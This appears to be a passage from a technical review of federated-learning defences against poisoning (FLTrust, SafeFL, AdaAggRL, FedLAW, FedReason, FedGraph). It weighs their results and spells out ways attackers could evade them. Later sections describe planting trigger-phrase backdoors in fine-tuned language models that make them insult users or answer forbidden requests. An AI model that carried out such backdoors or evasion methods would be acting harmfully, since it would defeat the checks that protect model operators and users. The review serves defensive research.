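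| Honest, data unlike the server's | (0, 1) | 0 | ignored |

An attacker gains nothing by enlarging an update. However, an attacker who partly agrees with the server still has some influence, while the last honest client has none.

On MNIST, training on the 100 root examples alone gave 79% accuracy, while FLTrust reached 95%. So the root dataset is too small to replace the clients, but large enough to show roughly which way training should go. FLTrust needs both parts of the formula. When Cao and colleagues let negative scores count, accuracy fell to 72% even without an attack, and when they left out the rescaling, a backdoor attack with enlarged updates cut accuracy to 6%.

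The experiments also included the Trim attack, which targets the trimmed mean and the median, with 20% of clients malicious. Under this attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25% with the median, 49% with Krum and 80% with FLTrust. Plain averaging without attackers reached 84%.

FLTrust also kept 80% under an adaptive attacker who knew every honest update and the server's update, and searched for the updates that would push the model furthest in the wrong direction. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) later reported malicious updates that kept high trust scores in many rounds, until their accumulated effect corrupted the model.

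FLTrust does not need an honest majority of clients because the server supplies the reference. Cao and colleagues proved a bound on the final error that holds for any number of malicious clients, assuming that the root dataset and all the clients' data come from one distribution. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the number of root examples. This factor is 100 for a million parameters and 100 examples, so the guarantee is loose for large models.

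### When the server's data are unlike the clients'

Cao and colleagues repeated their experiments with root datasets that contained too much of one class. This is the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Share of root data from one class | No attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 82% | 76% | 73% |
| 60% | 79% | 37% | 32% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

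At 60%, the model loses only three percentage points of accuracy when nobody attacks, so an operator who checks it before an attack would see little wrong. *XFED* (2026) found the same pattern on a dataset of shopping records, where bias in the root data lowered accuracy and made attacks more damaging. Its other tests of FLTrust used balanced root data, which favors the method.

Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, tested FLTrust on wildlife camera photographs from African semi-desert, savanna and grassland. The Trim attack lowered accuracy from 64% to 43%. They then gave each landscape its own root dataset and trust scores, and averaged the three results. With this change, the attack lowered accuracy only from 65% to 60%. Plain averaging was more accurate than either defence, both with and without attackers. Training lasted only 200 rounds.

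Separate root datasets also require more data. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 MNIST examples among ten groups instead of giving each group 100, accuracy without attackers fell from 96% to 79%. They could not reproduce the CIFAR-10 accuracy that Cao and colleagues reported, and suspect that Cao and colleagues used an undisclosed starting model or preprocessing step.

### Using the loss as a test

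The server can compute the loss of each client's model on the server's own examples instead of comparing the directions of updates. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) sorts clients into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, on the assumption that honest clients will be in the low-loss group. The method works with as few as one honest client and doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers. Its guarantees depend on the size and quality of the server's data.

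A high loss can also come from honest training on unusual data. Suppose the server has equal numbers of images from ten classes, and an honest client has only three of them. After local training, its model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on those three classes and 0.3 on the other seven. Its loss, the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities over the server's images, is 0.87. A malicious client with balanced data, whose model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every class, has a loss of 0.22, so a server that rejects the model with the higher loss would reject the honest client.

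Loss tests need labelled data, and some researchers have tried substitutes that are easier to get than real examples. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) tests handwriting models on 900 characters printed in a cursive font, at five angles and four sizes. Many of the handwriting classes cover both capital and small letters, but the printed set has only one of the two. *GuardFed* (2025) generates artificial table rows with a Gaussian copula, which models how each column is distributed and how the columns vary together, but fitting the copula still requires real records.

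*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) monitors the losses that clients report instead of using server data. In its experiments, the attacker manipulated these reports, which produced visible spikes. A client that sends a poisoned update but reports a plausible loss would go undetected.

### How SafeFL makes its own test data

Dou and colleagues object that a server cannot know how its clients' data are distributed, so it cannot collect a representative sample. Their detector, SafeFL, reconstructs test data from how the shared model changes early in training.

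For the first 25 rounds (30 on two of the datasets), the server groups the clients' models with k-means, averages the largest group, and stores the resulting shared model. It then creates 100 artificial examples, with inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, that would move the model along the same path. The objective is

$$\min_{X,Y}\ \lVert \hat w - w^{\alpha+\Delta}\rVert^2 \quad\text{where}\quad \hat w = f(X, Y, w^{\alpha}, \Delta)$$

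Here $w^\alpha$ is a stored model, $w^{\alpha+\Delta}$ is the model stored $\Delta$ rounds later, and $f$ trains $w^\alpha$ on the artificial examples for $\Delta$ steps. Dou and colleagues set $\Delta = 15$. The server picks $\alpha$ at random, measures how far the trained model is from $w^{\alpha+\Delta}$, and adjusts the examples to reduce that distance. It repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times, then keeps the finished examples for the rest of training.

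For example, suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and there is a single artificial value $y$, and each step moves $w$ a tenth of the way towards $y$. Fifteen steps from 0 lead to $0.794y$. If the stored path runs from 0 to 0.794, the server concludes that $y = 1$. It has recovered the value that training on the clients' data moves $w$ towards, without seeing the data. The artificial images only have to give honest and malicious models different losses, so they need not look like the clients' images.

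From then on, the server computes each client model's loss $l_i$ on the artificial examples. Dou and colleagues propose two ways to use it. The median version rejects every client whose loss is above the median and weights the rest by

$$r_i = \frac{1/l_i}{\sum_j 1/l_j}$$

The sum in the paper's formula covers all clients, including rejected ones, so the weights would add up to less than 1 and shrink the model every round. The sum presumably should cover only accepted clients.

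The clustering version groups the losses with mean-shift, a method that determines the number of groups from the data, and averages the models in the largest group. It can therefore keep every client when nobody attacks.

### What SafeFL achieved

Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image datasets against eleven attacks, with 30% of clients malicious and an attack in every round. They compared it with seven other detectors and three aggregation rules. In this default setting, the clustering version classified at least 94% of clients correctly for every attack and dataset. No backdoor succeeded on more than 11% of triggered images, whereas one succeeded on 80% with FLTrust.

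The adaptive attack produced these results:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clients classified correctly | CIFAR-10, model accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet, clients classified correctly | Tiny-ImageNet, model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFL, clustering | 95% | 80% | 95% | 51% |
| SafeFL, median | 89% | 78% | 93% | 49% |
| FreqFed | 82% | 79% | 77% | 42% |
| FLDetector | 85% | 65% | 75% | 29% |
| FLTrust | 70% | 62% | 71% | 41% |
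| Median of the updates | – | 21% | – | 25% |

Without attackers, the clustering version's models reached 84% and 54% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clustering version beats FreqFed, which analyses the frequency components of the model's weights, by 13 points in detection but by only one percentage point in model accuracy.

The attacker in this test knew all clients' models and the server's method, including SafeFL. Dou and colleagues do not say whether it also had the artificial examples. A real attacker could make a close copy of them, because they depend only on a few settings and the shared models, which the server sends to every client each round. The copy would differ somewhat because the procedure involves random choices. Access to the server's test images was enough to defeat Kim and colleagues' detector. The adaptive attack on SafeFL was untargeted, so nobody has yet tested a backdoor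 attack trained against a copy of SafeFL's examples.

In the training procedure that Dou and colleagues describe, each client takes a single step on one batch per round, which keeps its model close to the shared one. This probably makes honest clients easier to recognise, and it may be why the clustering version still classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10 when each client had data from only three classes. With longer local training, honest clients' losses could vary more.

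The other feature is how the data is divided, a method Cao and colleagues also used. Khan and colleagues showed that it produces groups of clients with almost identical data and datasets of nearly equal size, unlike real collections. They consider a Dirichlet split more realistic. Still, SafeFL did well on FEMNIST, where the differences between writers are real, classifying 94% to 100% of clients correctly.

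Detection also depends on the amount of artificial data. Against a combination of the Trim attack and a distributed backdoor, the clustering version's accuracy rose from 72% with 10 artificial examples to 98% with 150. Flagging no clients at all would have been almost as accurate as the 72% result. If clients add strong noise to their models for privacy, detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to between 81% and 91%, depending on the attack.

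### Results that the median version cannot produce

The median version accepts 50 of 100 clients in every round. If 30 are malicious and it rejects all of them, it must also reject 20 honest ones, so it cannot classify more than 80% correctly. The same calculation gives a ceiling for any share of attackers. These are the ceilings and the accuracies that Dou and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 for the Trim attack, the enlarged backdoor and the distributed backdoor:

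| Malicious clients | Highest possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 60% | 93–97% |
| 20% | 70% | 94–97% |
| 30% | 80% | 90–94% |
| 40% | 90% | 95–99% |

Every reported figure is above its ceiling. Dou and colleagues write that this version marks half the clients as suspicious in each round.

The first 25 rounds use k-means instead of the median, but even perfect detection in those rounds would raise the ceiling over 1,500 rounds only from 80% to 80.3%, too little to explain the difference. Ties could let more than half of the clients through, but different models rarely have equal losses. The experiments may have used a different threshold from the published one, but neither the paper nor its appendix confirms this.

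A second problem is that the reported accuracies do not match the reported false positive and false negative rates. Swapped labels on the two rates would explain the mismatch. In one test on STL-10, a set of labelled photographs, the results list FLDetector with a false positive rate of 100%, a false negative rate of 0% and an accuracy of 70%. A detector with those rates would flag every client and have an accuracy of only 30%. An accuracy of 70% fits a detector that flags nobody, which would have a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%.

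The appendix reports a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1.00 for FLDetector in the same test. These numbers fit if "positive" means honest, so that 70% of the accepted clients were honest and the detector accepted every honest client. A false positive would then be an attacker accepted as honest, but the main text defines it as an honest client flagged as malicious.

Even with the labels swapped, the median version's error rates do not match its rejection rule. Under the Trim attack on CIFAR-10, it would flag 13% of honest clients and miss 3% of attackers. It would therefore reject about 38 clients, but the rule requires 50.

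There are other errors. In the tests that vary the number of clients, eight of nine detectors have identical results against two different mixed attacks, and the ninth differs in one value. In the fairness tests, $q = 0.1$ is described as extreme heterogeneity, but with ten classes it gives all clients the same distribution. The clustering version has no fixed quota, so the 80% ceiling does not apply to it, and its results may be sound. But they come from the same experiments, so they need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

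### Attackers who are present from the start

SafeFL needs reliable shared models to build its test data, so it has to obtain them before it can run the test. In the early rounds, the server therefore uses k-means and assumes that the largest group is honest. A subtle attacker can pass this kind of comparison between clients by keeping its updates within the range of honest ones.

In the one-parameter example, suppose attackers get past the early filter and slow the model, so that it reaches only 0.318 after 15 steps instead of 0.794. The server then infers that $y = 0.4$. If the loss is half the squared distance from $y$, an honest client that later sends 1.0 has a loss of 0.18, and an attacker who sends 0.2 has a loss of 0.02. The median version would favour the attacker. The clustering version might still keep the honest clients, because it selects the largest group rather than the lowest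 losses, but only if the distorted examples still separate the two groups.

Dou and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the early rounds. The closest evidence is their comparison of clustering methods. Replacing k-means with mean-shift in those rounds, with no other change, reduced the clustering version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95–100% to 72–83%, depending on the attack. The later test evidently depends heavily on what the first filter accepts. With k-means, SafeFL withstood attacks that began in the first round, but none of them was designed to shape the test data.

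A server could run the early rounds with only a few clients it trusts. The examples would then reflect those clients' data, which brings back FLTrust's problem of an unrepresentative sample.

### Backdoors and ordinary loss

Even perfect test data may not expose a backdoor. A backdoor changes the model's answers to triggered images, which the loss on ordinary images doesn't measure. A large network can learn the backdoor and still classify ordinary images well. In one of Cao and colleagues' MNIST experiments with plain averaging, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label for every triggered image, yet classified 98% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 96% for a model trained without attackers. They suspect that the extra training images the attackers made helped the model generalise.

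SafeFL nevertheless caught most backdoor attackers, and Dou and colleagues show that malicious models had clearly higher losses halfway through training on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because attackers multiply their updates in both the enlarged and the distributed backdoor. Such a client's model has moved much too far and may do badly on any input, even though the averaged model would work well. If so, the loss test is detecting the enlargement, which a limit on the length of updates could also catch.

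The clustering version also classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly under three more advanced backdoor attacks, including the clean-label attack, which leaves the labels of the poisoned examples correct. Dou and colleagues assume that malicious models behave differently on the artificial examples, but they do not explain why a backdoor should raise the loss on images that lack its trigger. This makes it hard to predict whether the test would work against an attacker who keeps the update small and also trains the model to have a low loss on a copy of the examples.

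## Aggregation learned during training or chosen by a language model

Most of the detectors described so far make their final decision with a fixed rule, such as rejecting every client whose loss is above the median. Wan and Chen replaced the rule with a network that weights updates, but they trained it before deployment. A server can also keep learning how much to trust each client during federated training. This requires feedback, such as a falling loss, and an attacker who can influence that feedback can influence what the server learns.

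### How AdaAggRL estimates a client's data

An honest client trains on the same data every time the server picks it, so its updates should reflect the same kind of data each time. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaAggRL, a system based on this idea.

The server approximates each client's data by gradient inversion, a technique better known as a way to extract private data from updates. It works out the client's gradient $g_k$ from the change in parameters and the learning rate. Then it takes 16 blank images $D$ and adjusts them for 30 steps to minimise

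$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}_D,\ g_k\big) + \beta\,\text{TV}(D)$$

where $\nabla \mathcal{L}_D$ is the gradient that the images would produce, and TV, the total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. According to the 2024 preprint of the same paper, the results are too crude to show recognisable details. They only have to be good enough for comparing clients.

A ready-trained image network turns the images into feature vectors. The server measures the distance $d$ between two sets of vectors with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when they have the same distribution, and converts it into a similarity:

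$$S = 2\cos\big(\tanh(d/2)\big) - 1$$

A distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, and a distance of 2 gives 0.45. Each client ends up with four scores:

- how closely the invented images reproduce its gradient
- how similar its data look to the last time it took part
- how similar its data look to the average of the round's clients
- how similar its earlier data look to that average

The comparisons with the average matter because an attacker who poisons the same way every time also looks stable. Without these comparisons, the defence performed worse against explicit boosting, an attack that trains updates to cause chosen misclassifications and then enlarges them.

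### State, action and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which maps a state to an action, by rewarding actions that turn out well. In AdaAggRL the state is the table of scores, which has 40 numbers for ten clients. The action consists of a threshold $b$ between 0 and 1 and four weights $a_1,\dots,a_4$, one for each kind of score, that add up to 1. The server computes every client's weighted score and excludes clients whose score is at or below $b$ times the highest.

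Suppose an honest client scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8), and an attacker who is stable but unlike the others scores (0.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4). With equal weights and $b=0.7$, the honest client gets 0.85 and the attacker gets 0.625, just above the threshold of 0.595. If the policy changes the weights to (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), the honest client gets 0.82 and the attacker gets 0.49, which is below the new threshold of 0.574. The server also keeps a count for each client, adding one each time it excludes the client and subtracting one each time it accepts the client, and gives clients with a high count less weight.

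The reward is the fall in the shared model's loss, $\mathcal{L}(w_t) - \mathcal{L}(w_{t+1})$. Wang and colleagues define this loss over all the clients' data, which the server cannot see. If clients report the loss, attackers can report a large improvement whenever the policy accepts their updates, teaching it to favour them. If the server measures the loss on its own examples, it needs the clean data that AdaAggRL is meant to make unnecessary. Training the policy in a simulation prevents attackers from manipulating the reward, but the simulated attacks must then resemble the real ones.

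Even with a perfect reward, the policy can only reweight four similarities and move a threshold. If an attacker's four scores all resemble those of honest clients, the policy cannot exclude the attacker without also excluding honest clients.

### AdaAggRL against a learned attack

The experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with ten clients taking part in each of 500 rounds. One of the four attacks was itself learned. Its attacker estimates the clients' data from the shared models, builds a simulation of the whole system, and trains an attack policy in it by reinforcement learning. The other columns show explicit boosting, updates that point against the honest ones, and updates that the attacker optimises afresh each round. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

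| Rule | Boosting | Opposing direction | Optimised each round | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 72% | 70% | 73% | 9% |
| Median | 45% | 73% | 10% | 9% |
| FLTrust | 58% | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| AdaAggRL | 75% | 75% | 76% | 75% |

On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, the learned attack also reduced FLTrust's accuracy to 24%, while AdaAggRL's was 88%.

The comparison under the learned attack may be less exact than it looks. Of the 25 accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for other defences in that column, 24 are multiples of 1/200 or 1/32, as they would be if measured on 200 or 32 test images. AdaAggRL's accuracies vary in smaller steps. With 200 images, sampling error alone could shift FLTrust's 65% accuracy by several percentage points, but it could not explain the gap on EMNIST.

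The order of training also favoured the defence. According to the preprint, the attacker first trained against the older defences. The researchers then built a temporary defence, let the attacker improve against it, and trained the final defence against the improved attacker. A real attacker would be able to adapt again, this time to the final defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that it might optimise the damage while keeping the simulated data distribution stable. They leave this attack to future work and do not prove any limit on what it could achieve. They also did not test plain label flipping, which gets past FLDetector and may pass as stable here too.

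AdaAggRL and FLTrust both withstood up to 90% malicious clients in tests with two of the attacks on MNIST. This is surprising for AdaAggRL because it compares clients with an average that then comes mostly from attackers. Its policy can rely on stability instead, but that works only while the attackers behave erratically.

### A Q-network that raises and lowers trust

Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, gives every client a trust score that multiplies its weight. Each round, the server measures the direction of the client's model, its size, and its effect on accuracy on a small validation set. From these it updates an estimate of the probability that the client is malicious. A Q-network, which predicts the long-term reward of each possible action, then decides whether to raise, lower or keep the client's trust. The underlying update is

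$$TS_{t+1} = TS_t \times (1 - 0.3A + 0.2C)$$

where $A$ is the anomaly score and $C$ the quality of the client's contribution. A client with $A=1$ and $C=0$ loses 30% of its trust per round. But trust does not fall at all if $C$ is at least one and a half times $A$, so an attacker can pay for some suspicious behaviour with useful training.

The reward adds validation accuracy and the share of malicious clients correctly penalised, then subtracts terms for penalising honest clients and for the attack success rate. A simulator can compute all four, but the operator of a real server does not know which clients are malicious or what the trigger looks like. The operator can therefore measure only validation accuracy, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged.

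Even with the full reward, the backdoor grew stronger throughout training. Palit used CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five in each round, and a malicious share of 20%:

| Round | Accuracy | Attack success rate | AUC of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 42% | 20% | 0.63 |
| 30 | 57% | 26% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 62% | 43% | 0.50 |

By the end, the system ranked malicious clients no better than chance. Palit compared the Q-network only with other ways of controlling the trust scores, none of which got above about 16% accuracy, and not with plain averaging, Krum or FLTrust. The results don't show that the method reduces the backdoor. Palit also says the method suits secure aggregation, a protocol that hides individual updates from the server, but even its most restricted version measures the direction of each client's model.

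### Making the weights part of the training problem

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, need no separate policy. Their method, FedLAW, treats the weights $p_i$ as unknowns to optimise together with the model $w$:

$$\min_{w,\,p}\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(w) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i p_i = 1,\quad 0 \le p_i \le t,\quad \text{at most } s \text{ weights above zero}$$

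Without the last two conditions, the server could put all the weight on whichever client has the lowest loss. The cap $t$ prevents that, and the limit $s$ makes the server drop some clients. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, setting $s=n-f$ and $t=1/(n-f)$ excludes exactly $f$ clients and weights the rest equally. The cap limits each client's weight but not the combined weight of a group, so if 80 of 200 clients are attackers and all 80 are among the 120 selected, they hold two thirds of the weight.

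To choose the weights, FedLAW asks which group of clients would benefit most from the step that the group itself proposes. The server takes a trial step with the current weights, sends out the trial model $\hat w$, and collects new losses and gradients, so every update needs two exchanges with the clients. It then scores each client:

$$h_i = p_i + \beta\big(\alpha\,\langle g_i, \hat g\rangle - \mathcal{L}_i(\hat w)\big)$$

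Here $g_i$ is the client's original gradient, $\hat g$ is the weighted average of the new gradients, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. A client gets a high score if it agrees with the others and has a low loss. The server keeps the $s$ highest scores and adjusts them to satisfy the cap.

The experiments used 200 clients training on MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 10% to 40% of them malicious. The attacks were label flipping, reversed gradients, the small shifts of A Little Is Enough, a pair of attacks starting in rounds 2 and 5, and a "backdoor" that gave marked images random labels. Because that attacker doesn't choose the model's output, the test is weak evidence about real backdoors. With 40% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy under label flipping, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the best alternative. Bulyan's guarantee didn't apply, since it requires at least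 323 clients when 80 are malicious. Under reversed gradients and more heterogeneous data, FedLAW led by 59.4% to 56.2%, and under A Little Is Enough it roughly matched the strongest rules.

Parsa and colleagues set $s$ from the true number of attackers, as Gabrielli and colleagues did for FLANDERS. Parsa and colleagues credit part of FedLAW's gain to giving honest clients unequal weights. But when 40% of clients are malicious, their settings cap each weight at 1/110, about 9% above an equal share of 1/120, so most of the benefit probably comes from which clients FedLAW selects.

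### What a false loss can buy

FedLAW relies on losses that the clients report. Suppose five clients train a one-parameter model with equal weights and $\alpha=0.01$, the learning rate in the experiments. Four honest clients have a gradient of 1 and a loss of 0.50. The fifth client is an attacker and sends a gradient of −1, so the weighted average is 0.6. If the trial step barely changes the gradients, the attacker's disagreement with the average puts it at a disadvantage of only $0.01 \times 0.6 \times 2 = 0.012$. The attacker can therefore outrank every honest client by reporting a loss of 0.48, which is 0.02 lower than theirs, and no test for unusual losses would flag that value.

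With longer gradients, the attacker has to misreport its loss by more, since doubling the length of every gradient quadruples the margin. Parsa and colleagues also argue that overweighting a misaligned client strengthens the evidence against it in the next round. In the example, the evidence weakens instead. Once the attacker replaces one honest client, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the margin from 0.012 to 0.010. In one of their experiments, however, attackers who understated their losses still lost nearly all their weight, only later than usual.

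Their theory covers false losses, at a price. The resilience theorem assumes a limited spread among honest gradients and losses, and attackers' gradients no longer than the longest honest one, which the server can enforce by clipping. It bounds the distance between the expected aggregate and the true gradient, and guarantees a useful direction only if that distance is smaller than the gradient's length. When attackers may also lie about their losses, the bound is at least

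$$\sqrt{\frac{2f}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{f}{n-f}\,\bar m}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average honest loss. For 20 clients, four attackers, a loss of 0.5 and $\alpha=0.01$, this is 10, so the theorem says nothing about any gradient shorter than that. With truthful losses this term disappears, but the bound is still at least six times the spread between honest clients' expected gradients. Krum's worst case for the same numbers is at most 2.8 standard deviations. The two bounds measure slightly different errors, but learning the weights has clearly not produced a stronger guarantee.

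The proof of resilience also assumes that all selected clients have equal weights. It covers the best possible selection, but the algorithm takes one approximate step towards that selection each round.

A separate convergence theorem assumes smooth losses, a small fixed $\alpha$, and a $\beta$ that shrinks towards zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite. Under these conditions, the weights settle and the average squared gradient falls below a bound proportional to $\zeta^2+\sigma_F^2$, the squared bias plus the variance that remain in the aggregate. Training therefore gets close to a solution for whatever weights the server has settled on.

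An attacker can exploit the shrinking $\beta$ by training honestly until it is small. By then, the attacker has a full share of the weight and the server barely adjusts the weights. In the experiments, the weights typically settled within 20 rounds, but the latest attack began in round 5.

### A language model that writes the aggregation rule

In *FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), a large language model chooses how to combine the updates. Every ten rounds, the server calls Claude Opus 5.5, which examines the clients' models by running Python code in a restricted environment. It receives only what the code prints, up to 6,000 characters at a time, and may test six candidate models on 500 clean, labelled images. It then submits a short program that aggregates the updates until the next call. If the program fails, the server uses plain averaging for that round.

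The researchers carried out 168 training runs, 24 of them with FedReason and the rest with 14 baselines. Most had no attackers. In 12 paired comparisons with unevenly distributed classes, FedReason beat plain averaging ten times, by 1.26 percentage points on average. A 60-round run cost $0.79 in fees.

Only four FedReason runs involved attackers, two for each of two attacks. Three of ten clients either reversed and tripled their updates or trained on flipped labels. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

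| Rule | No attack | Reversed updates | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 87.3% | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Krum | 53.0% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| Median | 84.9% | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| FLTrust | 87.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| FedReason | 87.8% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

FedReason did worse than FLTrust in all four pairs, by 0.99 points on average. Both had the same 500 images, but FLTrust trains on them every round, while FedReason only tests models on them.

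The language model identified the reversed updates in round 1, although the attackers had distorted the summary table it received from the server. The table compares each update with the average of the others. The three enlarged updates dominated those averages, so the table flagged all seven honest clients. The model identified three updates of about triple the usual length that agreed with one another, and switched to the median similarity between pairs of clients. Its first program in one of these runs flagged any update more than three times the median length, and any whose median similarity was negative and clearly below the typical client's. Such a program is itself a set of fixed thresholds, so a shorter update that broadly agrees with the others would pass.

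Attackers who flipped labels took longer to exclude. The model had permanently excluded all three by round 11 in one run and round 21 in the other, partly by testing individual clients' models on the clean images.

In a run without attackers, where some clients trained smaller versions of the model, it also wrongly classified two of them as label flippers because their updates lowered the score for class 9. Neither client had any images of class 9, and honest training lowers the score for a class when its images are missing. The programs excluded the two clients in 36 of the last 40 rounds. In another run, the researchers withheld all feedback from the clean images, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 38.8% because the model kept a harmful weighting that its instructions had given as an example.

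Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues point out that clients cannot insert text into the language model's instructions, since the server formats everything from clients as numbers. But clients choose some of those numbers. The program in the published example weights accepted clients by the number of training examples they report, as plain averaging does. An attacker who passes the program's checks and claims ten times as many examples as all other accepted clients combined would get 91% of the weight, unless the language model detected the claim.

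An attacker can also exploit the schedule by behaving well in the rounds when the server calls the language model and attacking in the nine between, when only the program already in place defends against it. If an attacker crashes the program, the server falls back to plain averaging, under which reversed updates reduced the trained model to guessing. No round in the experiments fell back this way, but no attacker was trying to cause a crash. The attackers acted from the first round and did not adapt to the defence, and none used a backdoor or shifted its updates by amounts within the normal spread of honest ones.

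FedReason has no robustness guarantee. The server checks every result, but it accepts any change to the shared model with a norm up to ten times that of the largest client update, so an attacker can raise the limit by sending a larger update.

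## Detecting malicious contributors when many parties train a language model

FedReason uses a language model to defend the training of an image classifier. When the clients train a language model instead, their updates are much larger, and the damage from a malicious update may stay hidden until someone types a particular phrase.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, planted such backdoors in models that ten clients fine-tuned together. One trigger was the invented word "BadMagic", another was the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of a prompt, and a third worked only when three separate words appeared together. In one scenario, the trigger made the model insult the user. With four malicious clients and plain averaging, Llama 2 did so on 68% of triggered prompts, averaged over five backdoors, but on only about 1% of prompts without a trigger.

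### Updates confined to small adapters

Few clients have the hardware to retrain a whole language model, so they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each client freezes the pretrained weight matrices and learns a correction to some of them. For a matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ columns, the correction is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{q}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $a$ rows and $q$ columns, $A$ has $q$ rows and $b$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $q$ is much smaller than $a$ or $b$. With $q=8$, correcting a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights takes 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Chen and colleagues used a rank of 32 on Llama 2, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and each client still trained 16.8 million.

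LoRA also makes updates harder to compare, because different factors can produce the same correction. If one client sends $B=2$ and $A=3$ and another sends $B=-2$ and $A=-3$, both products are 6, although the factors are far apart. Averaging the factors gives $B=0$ and $A=0$, so the correction disappears. Honest clients start each round from the same factors, which keeps their updated factors close together, but an attacker can send any factors.

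Chen and colleagues argue that honest clients' updates differ widely because their texts differ, while malicious clients' updates are similar because those clients share a goal. A detector that flags outliers may therefore reject honest clients and keep the attackers.

### FedGraph compares positions in a similarity graph

FedGraph draws a graph in which each client is a point. It links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8, then describes each client by three numbers:

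- degree, the number of links it has
- betweenness, how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients
- closeness, which is higher the shorter its paths to the others

The server uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method, to find a cluster containing more than half of the clients, and rejects all clients outside it. The server doesn't need to train a network or have clean data.

Chen and colleagues give the numbers for two example rounds, each with four malicious and six honest clients. In both rounds, each attacker was linked only to the other three. The honest clients had no links in one round and five each in the other, but in both they had nearly identical numbers and formed the majority. FedGraph therefore rejects clients whose position in the graph is unusual, whether they agree too much or too little.

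The table shows how often triggered inputs produced the attacker's chosen behaviour, averaged over the five backdoors:

| Model and attack | Plain mean | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answering forbidden requests | 47% | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| Llama 2, insulting the user | 68% | 74% | 72% | 0% |
| Llama 2, refusing harmless requests | 61% | 59% | 60% | 7% |
| Llama 2, misjudging a text's sentiment | 72% | 76% | 68% | 41% |
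| Qwen 2.5, answering forbidden requests | 32% | 32% | 29% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, insulting the user | 34% | 32% | 33% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, refusing harmless requests | 56% | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5, misjudging a text's sentiment | 70% | 83% | 68% | 39% |

Some results are worse than these averages. On Llama 2, three backdoors still succeeded on 15% to 21% of triggered prompts, although the paper's abstract gives a rate below 10%. The success rate of roughly 40% in the sentiment tests is less alarming, because the models gave the attacker's label about as often without the trigger.

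FLAME and FreqFed barely helped. In the insult test on Llama 2, FLAME caught fewer than a fifth of the malicious clients and rejected half of the honest ones, which raised the attackers' share of accepted updates from 40% to just over half. FedGraph caught 95.5% of attackers and flagged 2.3% of honest clients.

Parts of this comparison look unreliable. In both refusal tests and the Qwen insult test, all 30 rates for FLAME and FreqFed are between 0.2 and 3.3 points below those for plain averaging, which is suspiciously regular. Some of these rates, such as 43.80%, cannot come from a single run on the 100 test prompts the paper describes.

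The models' general quality is also in doubt. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 255,749 for plain averaging, which is larger than the vocabulary of any model they tested, and 353 for FedGraph. A low attack success rate means little if the model can't write coherent text. In one of their comparisons, heavy random noise stopped every backdoor but left the model producing gibberish.

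None of the tested attackers disguised their similarity. Chen and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows the method, but the only adaptations they consider are using fewer clients or less poisoned data. FedGraph detected a lone attacker 30% to 40% of the time, though a lone attacker's backdoor rarely worked even with plain averaging. With three attackers and a trigger based on the date, FedGraph detected 17% of the attackers, and the backdoor succeeded on 34% of triggered prompts, compared with 31% without any defence.

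An informed attacker could do better by adding noise. Suppose the attackers' updates have a similarity of 0.95, and each attacker adds independent random noise half as long as its update. Their similarity falls to about 0.95/1.25 = 0.76, below the threshold. In the round where honest clients had no links, all ten clients would then have the same three numbers, and the server would accept them all. Averaging would cancel much of the noise but leave the shared backdoor.

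### HMP-GAE learns an embedding for each client

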